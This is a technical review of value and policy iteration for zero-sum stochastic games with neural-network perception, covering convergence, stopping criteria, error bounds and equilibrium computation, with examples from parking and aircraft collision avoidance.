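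One of their examples is a version of matching pennies on the interval from 0 to 1. The state moves 0.3 to the left if the players' choices match and 0.3 to the right if they don't. The interval has three parts with different payoffs. In one variant, a single round is worth 1/3 to player 1 in the left part, 0 in the middle and 10 in the right part. Over four rounds, the middle is worth more than the left part, presumably because it is closer to the right part. In another variant, each part has its own symmetric stakes, and the value is 0 everywhere for any number of rounds. A single region is then enough, but an algorithm that never merges regions would cut the interval at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

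Kinathil and colleagues had already published value iteration for simultaneous-move games with uncountably many states, over finitely many steps, and had run it for up to 20 steps. This qualifies the claim by Yan and colleagues that, to their knowledge, nobody had published value iteration or policy iteration for such games. Yan and colleagues add agents with local states and neural perception, a proof of convergence for infinite play, and policy iteration.

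### The parking run

Yan and colleagues tested their algorithm on the parking example with a Python prototype. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, it stopped after 46 sweeps, which took 3,825 seconds. For each of red's two possible targets, the final partition was the product of two 8 by 8 grids, one for each vehicle, giving 64 × 64 = 4,096 regions per target and 8,192 in total.

The run used the classifier that rounds coordinates up, not the trained network. Because each move shifts a vehicle by 0.5 or leaves it in place, the first pull-back cuts the unit cells into the quarters described earlier, which gives the 8 by 8 grid. For any given action, all points of a small square move into the same small square, so later pull-backs add no cuts. From then on, value iteration runs as it would on an ordinary game with 8,192 states. The run shows that the program works, but it provides little evidence about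 games whose partitions keep growing.

With 8,192 matrix games per sweep, 46 sweeps require solving about 377,000 games, at roughly 10 milliseconds per game if this takes up all of the running time. However, 42 sweeps should have been enough. The first sweep changes no value by more than 1,000, and each later sweep changes the values by at most 0.6 times as much as the one before. The 42nd sweep therefore changes them by at most 1000 × 0.6⁴¹, or about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold. Small errors in the linear programs may explain the four extra sweeps.

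Yan and colleagues show the results for one target and one position of the blue vehicle. Red's value is higher the closer red is to its target, except where red and blue share a cell and the model records a crash. In some places the strategy is surprising. For example, red moves left, away from its target, when its x-coordinate is between 1 and 1.5 and its y-coordinate is between 3.5 and 4. They explain that blue is closer to the target, so keeping away avoids a crash, and that red's target changes with probability 0.5 at each step. The second reason does not fit their definition of the game, in which the target can change only if both vehicles are approaching it. Red therefore keeps its target for that step by driving away.

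With the trained network, the partition would also stop changing, but only after many more cuts. The vehicle moves by 0.5 or not at all, so it always keeps the same position within whichever half-unit square it occupies. Its future percepts therefore depend on which square it is in and where it is within that square. With the rounding classifier, the position within the square makes no difference, because no borders run inside the squares. The trained network's borders do run through the squares, at slightly different places in different parts of the parking area.

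A rough estimate shows how much computation this would take. The 16 cells have 24 borders of about unit length between them, or 48 stretches of half that length, half of them roughly vertical and half roughly horizontal. If all 64 small squares were laid on top of one another and the stretches all ended up in different places, they would divide the small square into about 25 × 25 = 625 parts. That makes 64 × 625 = 40,000 regions for one vehicle and 1.6 billion for two vehicles with a given target, before any merging. At 10 milliseconds per matrix game, a single sweep for one target would take about half a year.

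## Computing strategies by policy iteration

Value iteration solves a matrix game in every region at every sweep, even after the strategies have stopped changing. Policy iteration ("policy" is another word for strategy) is meant to reduce that work by holding the strategies fixed for a while and computing their value.

With one player and finitely many states, policy iteration repeats two steps. *Evaluation* computes the expected discounted reward of the current strategy from every state by solving a system of linear equations. *Improvement* then uses these values to pick, in each state, the action with the highest reward plus discounted future value. The new strategy is better in at least one state and worse in none, unless the old one was already optimal. There are finitely many deterministic strategies, so the method ends at an optimal one.

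With two opposed players it is less clear what counts as an improvement, since whatever helps one of them hurts the other.

### Two older methods, and a game in which one of them cycles

Hoffman and Karp (1966) evaluate player 1's strategy by computing player 2's best reply to it over the whole infinite game. This gives the reward W that player 1's strategy guarantees. They then solve the matrix game in each state with W as the future value, and player 1 adopts the optimal distributions.

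The guarantee never falls, and each round raises it at least as much as a sweep of value iteration would. The backup TW is at least W, because player 1 could have kept the old distributions. Using the new strategy at every step, not just once, guarantees at least TW. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the true value by at most β.

The drawback is that the evaluation step has to find the best reply, which means solving a full one-player decision problem in every round, as Bertsekas (2021) points out in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, say that the number of such problems is at least of order 1/(1−β). They cite a 2013 theorem by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, but that theorem is an upper bound, and it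 concerns games in which the players take turns.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969) made the evaluation cheap by fixing both strategies, so that it is again a system of linear equations. The improvement step solves the matrix games and replaces both strategies at once. This is fast when it works, but it can go round in circles. Van der Wal (1978), in *Discounted Markov games*, gave the standard counterexample, and Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, work through its numbers. With the signs reversed so that player 1 maximises, there is one state in which anything happens, the discount factor is 0.75, and the rewards are:

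| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 3 | 6, and play ends with probability 2/3 |
| row 2 | 2 | 1 |

If V is the current guess for the value, the matrix game has these entries:

| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 3 + 0.75V | 6 + 0.25V |
| row 2 | 2 + 0.75V | 1 + 0.75V |

Suppose the players start with row 1 and column 1. The value of these choices satisfies V = 3 + 0.75V, so V = 12. At V = 12, the rows of the table are (12, 9) and (11, 10), and the optimal choices are row 2 and column 2. Their value satisfies V = 1 + 0.75V, so V = 4. At V = 4, the rows are (6, 7) and (5, 4), and the optimal choices are row 1 and column 1 again. The method therefore alternates between 12 and 4 forever and never reaches the true value, 8.

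The backup of this game shows what goes wrong. Solving the table for each V gives

- TV = 3 + 0.75V for V up to 6
- TV = 6 + 0.25V for V between 6 and 10
- TV = 1 + 0.75V for V from 10 upward

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method is a form of Newton's method. It extends the straight piece of TV at the current guess into a full line and moves to the point where that line satisfies V = TV. The first piece leads to 12, the middle one to the solution, 8, and the last to 4. From any starting guess below 6 or above 10, the method therefore alternates between 12 and 4 forever. This can't happen with a single maximising player, because TV is then a maximum of straight lines and bends only upward, whereas here it bends down at 6 and up at 10.

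Value iteration does not have this problem, and its values go from 12 to 10, 8.5 and 8.125. Hoffman and Karp's method needs two evaluations. The first shows that row 2 guarantees 4. Row 1 is the best choice in the table at 4, and the second evaluation shows that it guarantees 8.

### Repairs for games with finitely many states

In 1991 Filar and Tolwinski proposed shortening the Newton step until it reduces the sum of squared differences between V and TV. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, show that this can fail too, despite the original paper's convergence proof. Their counterexample has three states and a discount factor of 0.6, and only player 2 has a real choice. At the starting guess, two of player 2's actions are tied. If the method computes its direction from one of them, any step in that direction makes the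 other action better, and short steps increase the sum of squares, so the search for an acceptable step length never ends.

Badger and colleagues' own method, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, checks each jump before accepting it. The *residual* of a guess is the largest change a backup would make to it. If the jump doesn't reduce the residual by a factor of β, the method either repairs the new guess with a few backups or discards it and applies an ordinary backup to the old one. In van der Wal's game, the guesses 12 and 4 both have a residual of 2, so the strictest version rejects the jump from 12 to 4 and moves to 10 instead. It reaches 8 within two more rounds.

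On games with 200 to 1,000 states and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999, the median running time was 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method was just as fast on these games, but it got stuck in a cycle on some inventory problems. With a discount factor of 0.6, value iteration needs few sweeps, so the speedup is much smaller.

Winnicki and Srikant perform several backups before each choice of strategies, and prove that the method then converges exponentially fast. Two backups are enough in van der Wal's game. They turn 4 into 7.5 and 12 into 8.5, and the next jump from either value gives 8.

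Ren and colleagues keep Hoffman and Karp's scheme but replace the opponent's exact best reply with a smooth approximation, which suits large action sets. The approximation always makes the opponent a little too weak. For the strategy that picks each row with probability one half, the approximation gave a value of 7.06 at their most accurate setting, while the true guarantee is 7. They bound this error, and the bound has to be subtracted from the computed value to get a guarantee.

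Research on policy iteration continues in related settings. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) deals with games whose players don't see the whole state, and *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) deals with games in continuous time.

None of the exact evaluation methods above works in a continuous state space. In the line example, tossing a fair coin is optimal for both players in every state, so the value of this pair of strategies is V*, which takes infinitely many values. Although the strategies are simple, a finite list of regions, each with a single value, cannot represent V*. A method for continuous states therefore has to evaluate strategies in small steps.

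### Four updates in any order

Bertsekas's remedy proceeds in small steps. It builds on a single-player method that Bertsekas and Yu designed in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming* for networks of processors that update different states at different times. Yan and colleagues extend Bertsekas's remedy to neuro-symbolic games, with the players' roles swapped.

The main idea is to separate the two players' choices. Player 1 announces a mix u, meaning a probability distribution over its actions, and player 2 replies knowing u but not the action that chance will draw from it. By the minimax theorem, the announcement costs player 1 nothing. Player 2's strategy σ₂(s, u) now depends on the announced mix as well as the state. Four functions keep track of the values:

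- J₁(s) and J₂(s, u) hold the latest evaluations for player 1 and player 2.
- K₁(s) and K₂(s, u) change only when the player in question improves its strategy. (Yan and colleagues call them V₁ and V₂.)

Choose a constant γ that is greater than 1 but small enough that γβ is below 1. Write Q(s, u, a₂, V) for player 1's expected payoff in the table for state s if it uses the mix u, player 2 plays a₂, and V gives the future values. Each iteration performs one of these updates:

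1. Evaluate player 1: J₁(s) becomes (1/γ) · min{J₂(s, σ₁(s)), K₂(s, σ₁(s))}.
2. Improve player 1: K₁(s) becomes (1/γ) · max over u of min{J₂(s, u), K₂(s, u)}, and σ₁(s) becomes a mix that reaches this maximum.
3. Evaluate player 2: J₂(s, u) becomes the average of Q(s, u, a₂, γ·max{J₁, K₁}) over the actions a₂, weighted by σ₂(s, u).
4. Improve player 2: K₂(s, u) becomes the minimum over a₂ of Q(s, u, a₂, γ·max{J₁, K₁}), and σ₂(s, u) becomes an action that reaches this minimum.

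The updates may come in any order and with any frequency, as long as none of them stops permanently. The stored functions make each player pessimistic. Player 1 assumes the lower of J₂ and K₂, and player 2 assumes the higher of J₁ and K₁.

Van der Wal's game shows how this stops the cycle. Let p be the probability that player 1 plays row 1, and suppose γJ₁ and γK₁ are both 12. Column 2 is then player 2's best reply to every mix of rows, so player 2's policy improvement and evaluation steps set both K₂ and J₂ to 10 − p. Player 1's best mix is p = 0, meaning always row 2, and player 1's improvement and evaluation steps lower γK₁ and γJ₁ to 10.

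With the older method, repeatedly evaluating row 2 against column 2 lowered the value to 4. With the newer method, the first evaluation gives J₂ = 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5, and γJ₁ then becomes 8.5 too. The next evaluation uses the larger of γJ₁ = 8.5 and γK₁ = 10, so J₂ stays at 8.5 however often the evaluation is repeated. Only new policy improvements can change the values further, and they move them towards 8.

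### Keeping every function finite

The improvement steps must produce measurable strategies even where several mixes are equally good. Yan and colleagues ensure this by keeping all six objects in classes with finite descriptions. J₁, K₁ and σ₁ are piecewise constant. J₂, K₂ and σ₂ also use a finite partition of the states, and within each region they depend only on the mix. J₂ and K₂ are piecewise linear in the mix, and σ₂ is piecewise constant in it.

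For models whose regions are all polytopes, each update preserves these classes:

- To evaluate player 1, overlay the partitions of σ₁, J₂ and K₂. All states in a piece have the same mix and the same two functions of the mix, so J₁ is constant there.
- To improve player 1, overlay the partitions of J₂ and K₂. All states in a piece pose the same maximisation problem, so one solution serves for the whole piece.
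- To evaluate player 2, pull the partitions of J₁ and K₁ back through the dynamics, as in value iteration, and overlay the partition of σ₂. Each piece then has a single table. Wherever σ₂ is constant in u, the new J₂ is a weighted sum of table entries and is linear in u.
- To improve player 2, pull back in the same way. Each column's payoff is linear in u, and K₂ is the smallest of these finitely many linear functions. The best column is constant on each of finitely many polytopes of mixes.

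A program can store K₂ as one table per region, with the linear functions as its columns. Only the two updates for player 2 pull cuts back through the dynamics.

### One round of the line example

If all functions start at zero and the updates run in the order improve player 2, evaluate player 2, improve player 1, evaluate player 1, then γJ₁ and γK₁ both equal the reward after the first round.

In the second round, take any x from 0 to 1 and let player 1 stay with probability p. Matching choices lead to a state worth 0 and differing choices to a state worth 1, which counts 0.6 after discounting. If player 2 stays, the choices differ with probability 1 − p and player 1's payoff is 0.6(1 − p). If player 2 switches, it is 0.6p. The improved function is therefore

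K₂(x, p) = 0.6 · min(p, 1 − p),

and player 2 switches when p is below one half and stays when it is above. Evaluating this reply gives J₂ the same values. Player 1's improvement maximises the function, finds p = ½, and sets γK₁ to 0.3, the value that the second sweep of value iteration gave for these states.

The results agree because, in this order, J₂ always equals K₂ when player 1 uses them, so every round reproduces one sweep exactly. Other orders can be slower. For example, if player 1 improved before the evaluation of player 2, J₂ would still be 0 from the first round, and the new K₁ would also be 0.

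### Why the values converge

For a fixed pair of strategies, Yan and colleagues combine the four updates into a single operator that performs them all at once. Player 1's updates multiply differences by at most 1/γ and player 2's by at most γβ, while taking a minimum or maximum never increases them. The operator is therefore a contraction with factor

max(1/γ, γβ).

The best choice is γ = 1/√β, which makes both terms equal to √β. With β = 0.6, γ is about 1.29 and the contraction factor is about 0.775. Two steps of the operator multiply the error bound by β, the same reduction as one sweep of value iteration.

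At the operator's fixed point, γK₁ equals V* whatever the strategies are, but J₁ and J₂ depend on them. Since the strategies change during a run, the operator's fixed point moves too, and the published proof doesn't explain why the values converge all the same. A one-sided measure of error fills the gap. Let K₁* and K₂* be the correct values of K₁ and K₂, and let E be the largest of these four quantities over all states and mixes:

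- the error of K₁, in either direction
- the error of K₂, in either direction
- the amount by which J₁ exceeds K₁*
- the amount by which J₂ falls short of K₂*

A J₁ that is too low does no harm because the updates use only the larger of J₁ and K₁, and a J₂ that is too high is harmless for the same reason. Evaluating player 1's current mix never gives a higher value than the best mix would, so a poor strategy can't make J₁ too high. Likewise, a poor reply can't make J₂ too low. Each update therefore leaves an error of at most max(1/γ, γβ) · E in the function it changes. After all four updates have run, in any order, E has shrunk by at least that factor, however poor the intermediate strategies were.

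The constant γ is needed only for the proof. If a program stores γJ₁ and γK₁ instead of J₁ and K₁, γ disappears from all four updates, so the choice of γ does not affect the values or strategies.

### What the method saves

Yan and colleagues say that the algorithm's computations are less demanding and that it converges faster because it avoids solving matrix games and one-player decision problems, but the theory supports only part of this claim.

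Player 1's improvement is still an optimisation over all mixes. When J₂ and K₂ agree, it maximises the smallest of several linear functions, one per column, and this is exactly the linear program for a matrix game from the first section. When they differ, it can take several linear programs, one for each piece on which the function is linear. Yan and colleagues also extract the final strategies by solving one matrix game per region with the computed values. (How much such a strategy can lose is a matter for the next section.)

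Faster convergence isn't guaranteed either. Suppose the rewards are never negative and all functions start at zero, as in the line example. Player 1 never assumes a value greater than K₂, and K₂ changes only when player 2 improves. By induction, after k improvements of player 2, γK₁ is at most the result of k sweeps of value iteration. That result is at most V*, so extra evaluations cannot bring γK₁ closer to V* than those k sweeps do.

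The number of regions doesn't fall either, because looking one step further ahead requires another pull-back. In the game of binary digits, for example, the only possible strategies are optimal from the start, but adding up the first t digits still requires 2ᵗ regions.

The method can reduce the number of linear programs to solve, because evaluating player 1 only requires looking up a function at a known mix. A program could therefore improve player 1 rarely and run the faster updates in between. Whether this saves time overall depends on how many more rounds it then needs. Yan and colleagues report no measurements, because they implemented only value iteration. They say policy iteration is harder to implement and requires a distributed, asynchronous framework, though their theorem also allows one processor to run the four updates in a fixed order.

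An implementation would also have to deal with the possibility that the maximum in player 1's improvement does not exist. Bertsekas assumes in a footnote that it does. Yan and colleagues require J₂ to be linear only within each piece, so it may jump between pieces, as can happen when player 2's reply is out of date.

In a game with β = ½, player 1 first chooses a row while player 2 simultaneously chooses a column. Player 1 earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Column 1 then leads to a state where player 1 receives a single penalty of 1, and column 2 leads to a state where nothing more happens. The algorithm's first round does not yet account for this penalty. If player 1 picks row 1 with probability p, player 2's best reply therefore seems to be column 2 when p < ½ and column 1 when p ≥ ½, and K₂ is min(p, 1 − p).

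Suppose we now run the updates for player 1, which bring the penalty into J₁ and K₁, and evaluate player 2's old reply again. J₂ becomes p for p < ½ and ½ − p for p ≥ ½. Player 1 has to maximise the smaller of J₂ and K₂, which rises towards ½ as p approaches ½ from below but drops to 0 at p = ½, so no mix reaches ½.

A simple fix is to store the supremum, here ½, as γK₁ and any mix that comes close to it as σ₁. The convergence argument above still holds because it doesn't depend on how good the strategies are. Later updates correct the value to ¼, which player 1 can guarantee with p = ¼.

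If the partition stops changing, as in the parking run, these techniques are unnecessary. A program can treat each region as one state and apply Badger and colleagues' method directly, with exact evaluations and a proof of convergence.

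## Deciding when to stop and what the answer guarantees

Value iteration and policy iteration approach the true value function V* but may never reach it, so the user eventually has to stop with an approximation. The user then needs to know how far the computed values can be from V* and how much value the computed strategy can lose. When rewards are discounted, bounds on both follow from the contraction property by short arguments.

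### Bounding the error of the values

Let R be the largest absolute reward. A run that starts from zero has an initial error of at most R/(1−β), and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most β, so after t sweeps

largest error ≤ βᵗ · R/(1−β).

This bound is available before the run starts. Another one uses the run itself. Suppose the last sweep turned V into TV and changed no value by more than d, and let e be the largest error of TV. The error of V is then at most d + e, and the sweep reduced it at least by the factor β, so e ≤ β(d + e). Solving for e gives

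e ≤ β/(1−β) · d.

To guarantee an error of at most δ, the program must therefore continue until d is at most (1−β)δ/β. In *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, Feng and Guo (2026) prove the same rule, with the largest discount factor in place of β, for games in which either player can also end the game and the discount factor depends on the state.

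The argument doesn't depend on how V was computed, so it also covers policy iteration. Applying one extra sweep to the final γK₁ is enough to bound the error.

In the line example, R = 1 and β = 0.6, so the error after t sweeps is at most 2.5 × 0.6ᵗ. This is 0.015 after 10 sweeps and 0.009 after 11, so 11 sweeps are enough for an error of 0.01. The rule based on the last change also stops at sweep 11. A discount factor near 1 makes everything more expensive:

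| Rewards between −1 and 1 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps that ensure a value error of 0.01 | 11 | 917 |
| Last change that ensures this error | 0.0067 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum strategy loss per unit of value error | 3 | 198 |
| Sweeps that ensure a strategy loss of 0.01 | 13 | 1,443 |

The same absolute error is a stricter requirement for β = 0.99, because values can then be as large as 100 instead of 2.5. Even for the same relative error, 0.4% of the largest possible value, the bound requires 550 sweeps. If the number of regions doubled at every sweep, as in the game of binary digits, no computer could store the result.

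### Bounding the loss of the strategy

The last two rows of the table concern the strategy that player 1 gets by solving the matrix games built from an approximate value function V. Let η be the largest error of V, and let L be the most that this strategy can lose, compared with V*, in any state. The tables built from V have values at most βη below V*. The strategy secures these table values only if the future is worth V. What it really secures in later states may be lower than V by up to η + L, which costs at most another β(η + L). So L ≤ βη + β(η + L), and therefore

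L ≤ 2βη/(1−β).

*Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) extended error bounds of this kind from one player to two. The two-player bounds can't be improved in general, because they are already tight for a single player.

For a particular run, one can often do much better. Let c be the largest decrease of any value in the last sweep, with c = 0 if no value fell. By the same kind of argument, the strategy found in that sweep secures at least

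TV(s) − βc/(1−β)

from every state s. Increases don't matter for this bound. They matter only for the upper bound on V*, which is TV(s) plus β/(1−β) times the largest increase.

This suggests starting from below. If V⁰ is −R/(1−β) everywhere, no sweep can lower any value. Every computed value is then a reward that player 1 can secure with the strategy from the same sweep, however early the run ends. Feng and Guo's iteration also starts from below, because its initial guess is the payoff player 1 would get by ending the play at once. In the line example, starting from zero has the same effect because no reward is negative. After four sweeps, the strategy guarantees 2.176 from x = 2.

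### Measuring the change in every region

The published algorithm stops when the distance between successive value functions is at most a threshold ε. Yan and colleagues state that this does not guarantee an ε-optimal solution. One reason is that the bound on the remaining error is β/(1−β) times the distance, where β is the discount factor. This multiplier is 1.5 at β = 0.6 and 99 at β = 0.99. Another reason is that they suggest measuring the distance as the largest difference over a finite set of points, which can miss larger differences elsewhere.

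Sample points can miss a small region. Suppose the reward is 1 in a region that covers one ten-thousandth of the space and 0 elsewhere, and player 1 has an action that leads into this region from anywhere. With β = 0.6, the true value is 2.5 inside the region and 1.5 outside. The first sweep changes values only inside the region. A thousand random sample points, like the tests in the first section, would probably all miss it. If they do, the algorithm measures a change of 0 and stops, with a value of 0 everywhere outside the region.

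The program can measure the exact sup norm distance between the old and new value functions with almost no extra computation. If it never merges regions, each new partition refines the previous one, so both functions are constant on every new region. The program already picks one state per region to build the table, so it only needs to compare the old and new values at these states. If it does merge regions, it can overlay the two partitions and compare the functions on each piece.

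If the last change in the parking run was truly 10⁻⁶, the error would be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Yan and colleagues do not explain why the run took four more sweeps than the sup norm bound allows.

### Rounding errors

These bounds assume exact arithmetic. If the solver's errors change the value of each matrix game by up to ρ, they add at most ρ/(1−β) to the final error, which is 2.5ρ at β = 0.6 and 100ρ at β = 0.99. Errors in the polytopes are harder to bound. Linear programming solvers typically allow small violations of the inequalities, such as 10⁻⁷, so they can return the wrong answer when checking whether a very thin polytope is empty. Computing with exact fractions avoids this, but it is slower, and the fractions grow longer with every pull-back.

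Another problem is that the computed regions describe the network as a mathematical function, while the running network rounds after every operation, so its output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The network's inputs can also contain rounding errors. Suppose a parking vehicle moves 0.1 per step and tracks its position by adding up the steps in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. After 20 steps from 0, its exact position is 2, which is in the second cell, but its stored position is 2.0000000000000004, which the rounding classifier assigns to the third.

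A tiny error can have a large effect because value functions jump at borders, as V⁴ does at x = 1.25 in the line example.

The method described earlier for approximate preimages can restore the guarantee. If rounding changes each score by at most ρ, the label is certain wherever the highest score exceeds every other score by more than 2ρ. In the remaining band, player 2 chooses the percept from the labels that rounding could produce. The width of the band depends on the number format. For example, if an output layer adds 11 terms of size up to 10, the standard worst-case estimate is that rounding in this layer alone can change a score by about 0.00007 with 32-bit numbers and by about 0.6 with 16-bit numbers. On low-precision hardware, the band may therefore cover a substantial part of the space.

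### From a discounted value to the probability of a crash

Even an exact discounted value barely reflects crashes late in a run, like the one ten steps ahead in the first section. To learn more about them, the user can run a separate computation in which the first crash costs 1 and ends the play, and nothing else earns a reward. If the crash happens at step τ, the discounted cost is β^τ, and if there is no crash the cost is 0. Let D be the expected cost that the agent's strategy can guarantee not to exceed. A crash within n steps costs at least βⁿ, so whatever the opponent does,

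probability of a crash within n steps ≤ D/βⁿ.

With D = 0.001 and β = 0.6, the bound is 1.3% for 5 steps and 16.5% for 10 steps. From 14 steps on, it exceeds 100%, so it is useless. With β = 0.99 and the same D, the bound is 0.27% for 100 steps and stays below 100% up to 687 steps.

Setting β to 1 and running n sweeps from zero gives the exact probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps n under optimal play. The result is still piecewise constant because the proof that a backup preserves finitely many regions doesn't use the discount factor. The strategy then depends on the number of steps left, so the program has to keep the solutions from every sweep.

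The probability of *ever* crashing can be very different from the expected discounted cost. If the first "left" percept counts as a crash in the line example and play starts from x = 2, player 2 can make a crash certain by tossing a fair coin at each step. The choices then match half the time whatever player 1 does, so four matches in a row, which always lead to "left", eventually happen. But a crash from this starting point takes at least three matches in a row, and with optimal play the expected time until the crash is between 14 and 30 steps. At β = 0.6, the expected discounted cost is therefore between 0.014 and 0.046, even though the agent crashes with probability 1.

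### Goals without a discount

With β = 1 and no limit on the number of steps, the backup is no longer a contraction, and the usual stopping rule fails even in a trivial system. An agent that crashes with probability 0.000001 at every step is certain to crash eventually, but the first sweep raises its computed crash probability only from 0 to 0.000001. A program that stops when values change by less than 0.00001 therefore stops after that sweep and reports a crash probability of 0.000001 instead of 1.

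Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, illustrate a further problem with a small game. A player wants to get home without being hit by the opponent's only snowball. The player can hide or run, and the opponent can throw or wait. If V is the probability of getting home from the hiding place, the table is

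| | throw | wait |
|---|---|---|
| run | 0 | (1 + V)/3 |
| hide | 1 | V |

Sweeps from V = 0 give 0.25, then 0.36, and converge to the true value, 0.5, but sweeps from V = 1 stay at 1. For any V between 0.5 and 1, hiding is at least as good as running in both columns and secures V, so the backup returns V unchanged. All these numbers are fixed points, but only the smallest is the value of the game. The backup does not account for the possibility that a player who always hides never gets home.

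Grobelna and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound together and stop when the bounds are close enough. To make the upper bound converge, they look for *end components*, sets of states that the two players could jointly stay in forever. After each sweep, they lower the upper bounds in these sets to what the player can achieve by leaving. They describe this as the first correct stopping criterion for such games. One previous attempt could return upper bounds below the true value. Another, in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019), could fail to converge if the game had end components. In the worst case, the number of sweeps the new method needs grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

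*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) presents a faster way to handle loops that a turn-based game exits only with some probability. It tracks the probability of having reached the target and the probability that the outcome is still undecided. In the one-in-a-million system, these are 0.000001 and 0.999999 after one step. If the same odds apply at every step, the total probability of a crash is 0.000001/(1 − 0.999999) = 1, so the method finds the correct value after one sweep. It performed about as well as other sound methods overall and clearly better on systems with such loops. The paper leaves simultaneous choices to future work.

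Both methods require finitely many states. They could handle the parking example with the rounding classifier, where the partition stops changing, but not a game whose partition keeps growing. No algorithm can solve the problem in general. In their work on finite-horizon equilibria, Yan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Akintunde and colleagues that reachability over unlimited time is undecidable for neuro-symbolic games, even without probabilities. The game of binary digits suggests why. Piecewise linear motion can read and change the digits of a coordinate, and with two coordinates it can simulate any computer program. Deciding whether the state ever enters a certain region is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts.

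Proofs may still be possible for particular systems. Suppose a piecewise constant function U is never negative, equals 1 at every crash state, and does not increase anywhere under an undiscounted backup in which the agent minimises and the opponent maximises. If the agent plays the strategy from that backup, the expected value of U never rises during play, so the probability of ever crashing from a state s is at most U(s). Checking a proposed U takes one sweep, but finding a useful one may be hard or impossible.

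### Agents that are not opposed

Another driver usually wants to park too and avoid a crash. Treating that driver as an opponent gives a valid guarantee, but often a very low one. The alternative is to give each agent its own reward and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a *correlated equilibrium*, each agent receives a recommended action from a shared signal, and no agent can gain by disobeying. Neither equilibrium offers the protection of a zero-sum value, because an agent that deviates may still hurt the others even though it cannot gain.

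Value iteration is also harder with equilibria, because a state can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so a backup has no single value to use. Yan and colleagues therefore consider a limited number of steps from one starting state. They build the tree of all possible plays and run the network at every state in it. This works for any network and needs no partition, but the result applies only to that starting state. They require the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the tree onward, and among these equilibria they look for the one with the highest *social welfare*, the sum of the agents' expected rewards.

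Backward induction picks the best equilibrium at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. Yan and colleagues show that this can make social welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, arbitrarily low. In their example, one branch of the tree leads to a state with three equilibria, whose payoffs for the two agents are (0, 8), (0, 1.6) and (5, 2). Backward induction picks (0, 8) because it has the highest sum. Agent 1 would then get nothing from this branch, so it chooses another, where the payoffs are 1 for agent 1 and 1 + φ for agent 2, with φ negative. If φ is −100, the social welfare is −98. Had the method picked (5, 2), agent 1 would have chosen the first branch, and the social welfare would have been 7.

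Optimising all decisions in the tree together avoids this mistake, but the resulting nonlinear program grows exponentially with the number of steps. Yan and colleagues' compromise, *frozen subgame improvement*, starts from any equilibrium, such as one found by backward induction. It then repeatedly picks one path through the tree and optimises the decisions on that path while keeping all others fixed. The strategies remain an equilibrium after every round and the social welfare never falls, though it may not reach the optimum.

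The experiment used two vehicles and two parking spots in a 5 by 4 grid. Each move reduces a vehicle's reward by 1, and in one version the second vehicle gets a bonus of 5.5 for visiting a certain cell. The percepts give the exact cells, so the experiment does not test neural perception. Without the bonus, backward induction and frozen subgame improvement both found the best Nash equilibrium, with a total reward of −5. With the bonus, frozen subgame improvement found an equilibrium with a total of −4.5, while backward induction produced the same strategies as before. For correlated equilibria with six steps, the second vehicle collected the bonus under backward induction but then had too little time to park, and the total was −2.5. Under the improved strategies, both vehicles parked and the total was higher. All these computations took less than five seconds.

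The second experiment used the real collision avoidance networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units. When both pilots wanted to increase their vertical separation, the aircraft reached a safe distance sooner than in the zero-sum analysis. This is to be expected, because in the zero-sum game the other pilot works against the separation. In another version, the pilots also cared about their trust in the system and, once more than 200 feet apart, about fuel. They started 50 feet apart:

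| Seconds until horizontal separation is lost | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation reached, in feet | 82 | 123 | 199 |
| Advisories ignored | 0 | 0 | 20–25% |
| States, if trust changes predictably | 100 | 836 | 6,997 |
| States, if trust changes randomly for both pilots | 251 | 3,174 | 36,639 |

For the networks, a vertical separation of at least 100 feet is safe, but the pilots could not reach it in two seconds. With random trust, building the four-second model took about 25 minutes, but finding the equilibria by backward induction took less than half a minute. The main obstacle to longer horizons was therefore the number of states, which grew roughly twelvefold with each additional second.

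## Agents that see only their percepts

The values computed so far apply either to a player 1 who knows the exact environment state or to a fixed controller. An agent that must choose its actions from percepts alone may only be able to guarantee a much lower value.

Suppose that all positions in one cell give the same percept. From the left half of the cell, "up" leads to a goal with reward 1000 and "down" leads to a crash with reward −1000. From the right half, the outcomes are swapped. Play ends after the move, and the reward comes at the next step, so it is multiplied by β = 0.6. A player who sees the position always picks the move that leads to the goal, so the value is 600 everywhere in the cell. For an agent that sees only its percept, and for which both halves are equally likely, the expected value of "up" is ½ × 600 − ½ × 600 = 0. The expected value of "down", or of any mix of the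 two, is also 0.

A player who sees the full state can ignore the extra information, so that player can use any percept-based strategy. The value computed under full observation, averaged over the possible starting states, is therefore an upper limit on what a percept-limited agent can secure. If this limit is low, no percept-based controller can do well, but a high limit doesn't show that the agent does well.

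Fixing a percept-based controller avoids this problem because player 1 then has no choices left that could depend on the exact state. But this requires finding a good controller first. In the parking example, red's table has 512 entries with at least four possible actions each, so there are more than 10³⁰⁸ deterministic tables, and a controller that also uses past percepts may do better than all of them.

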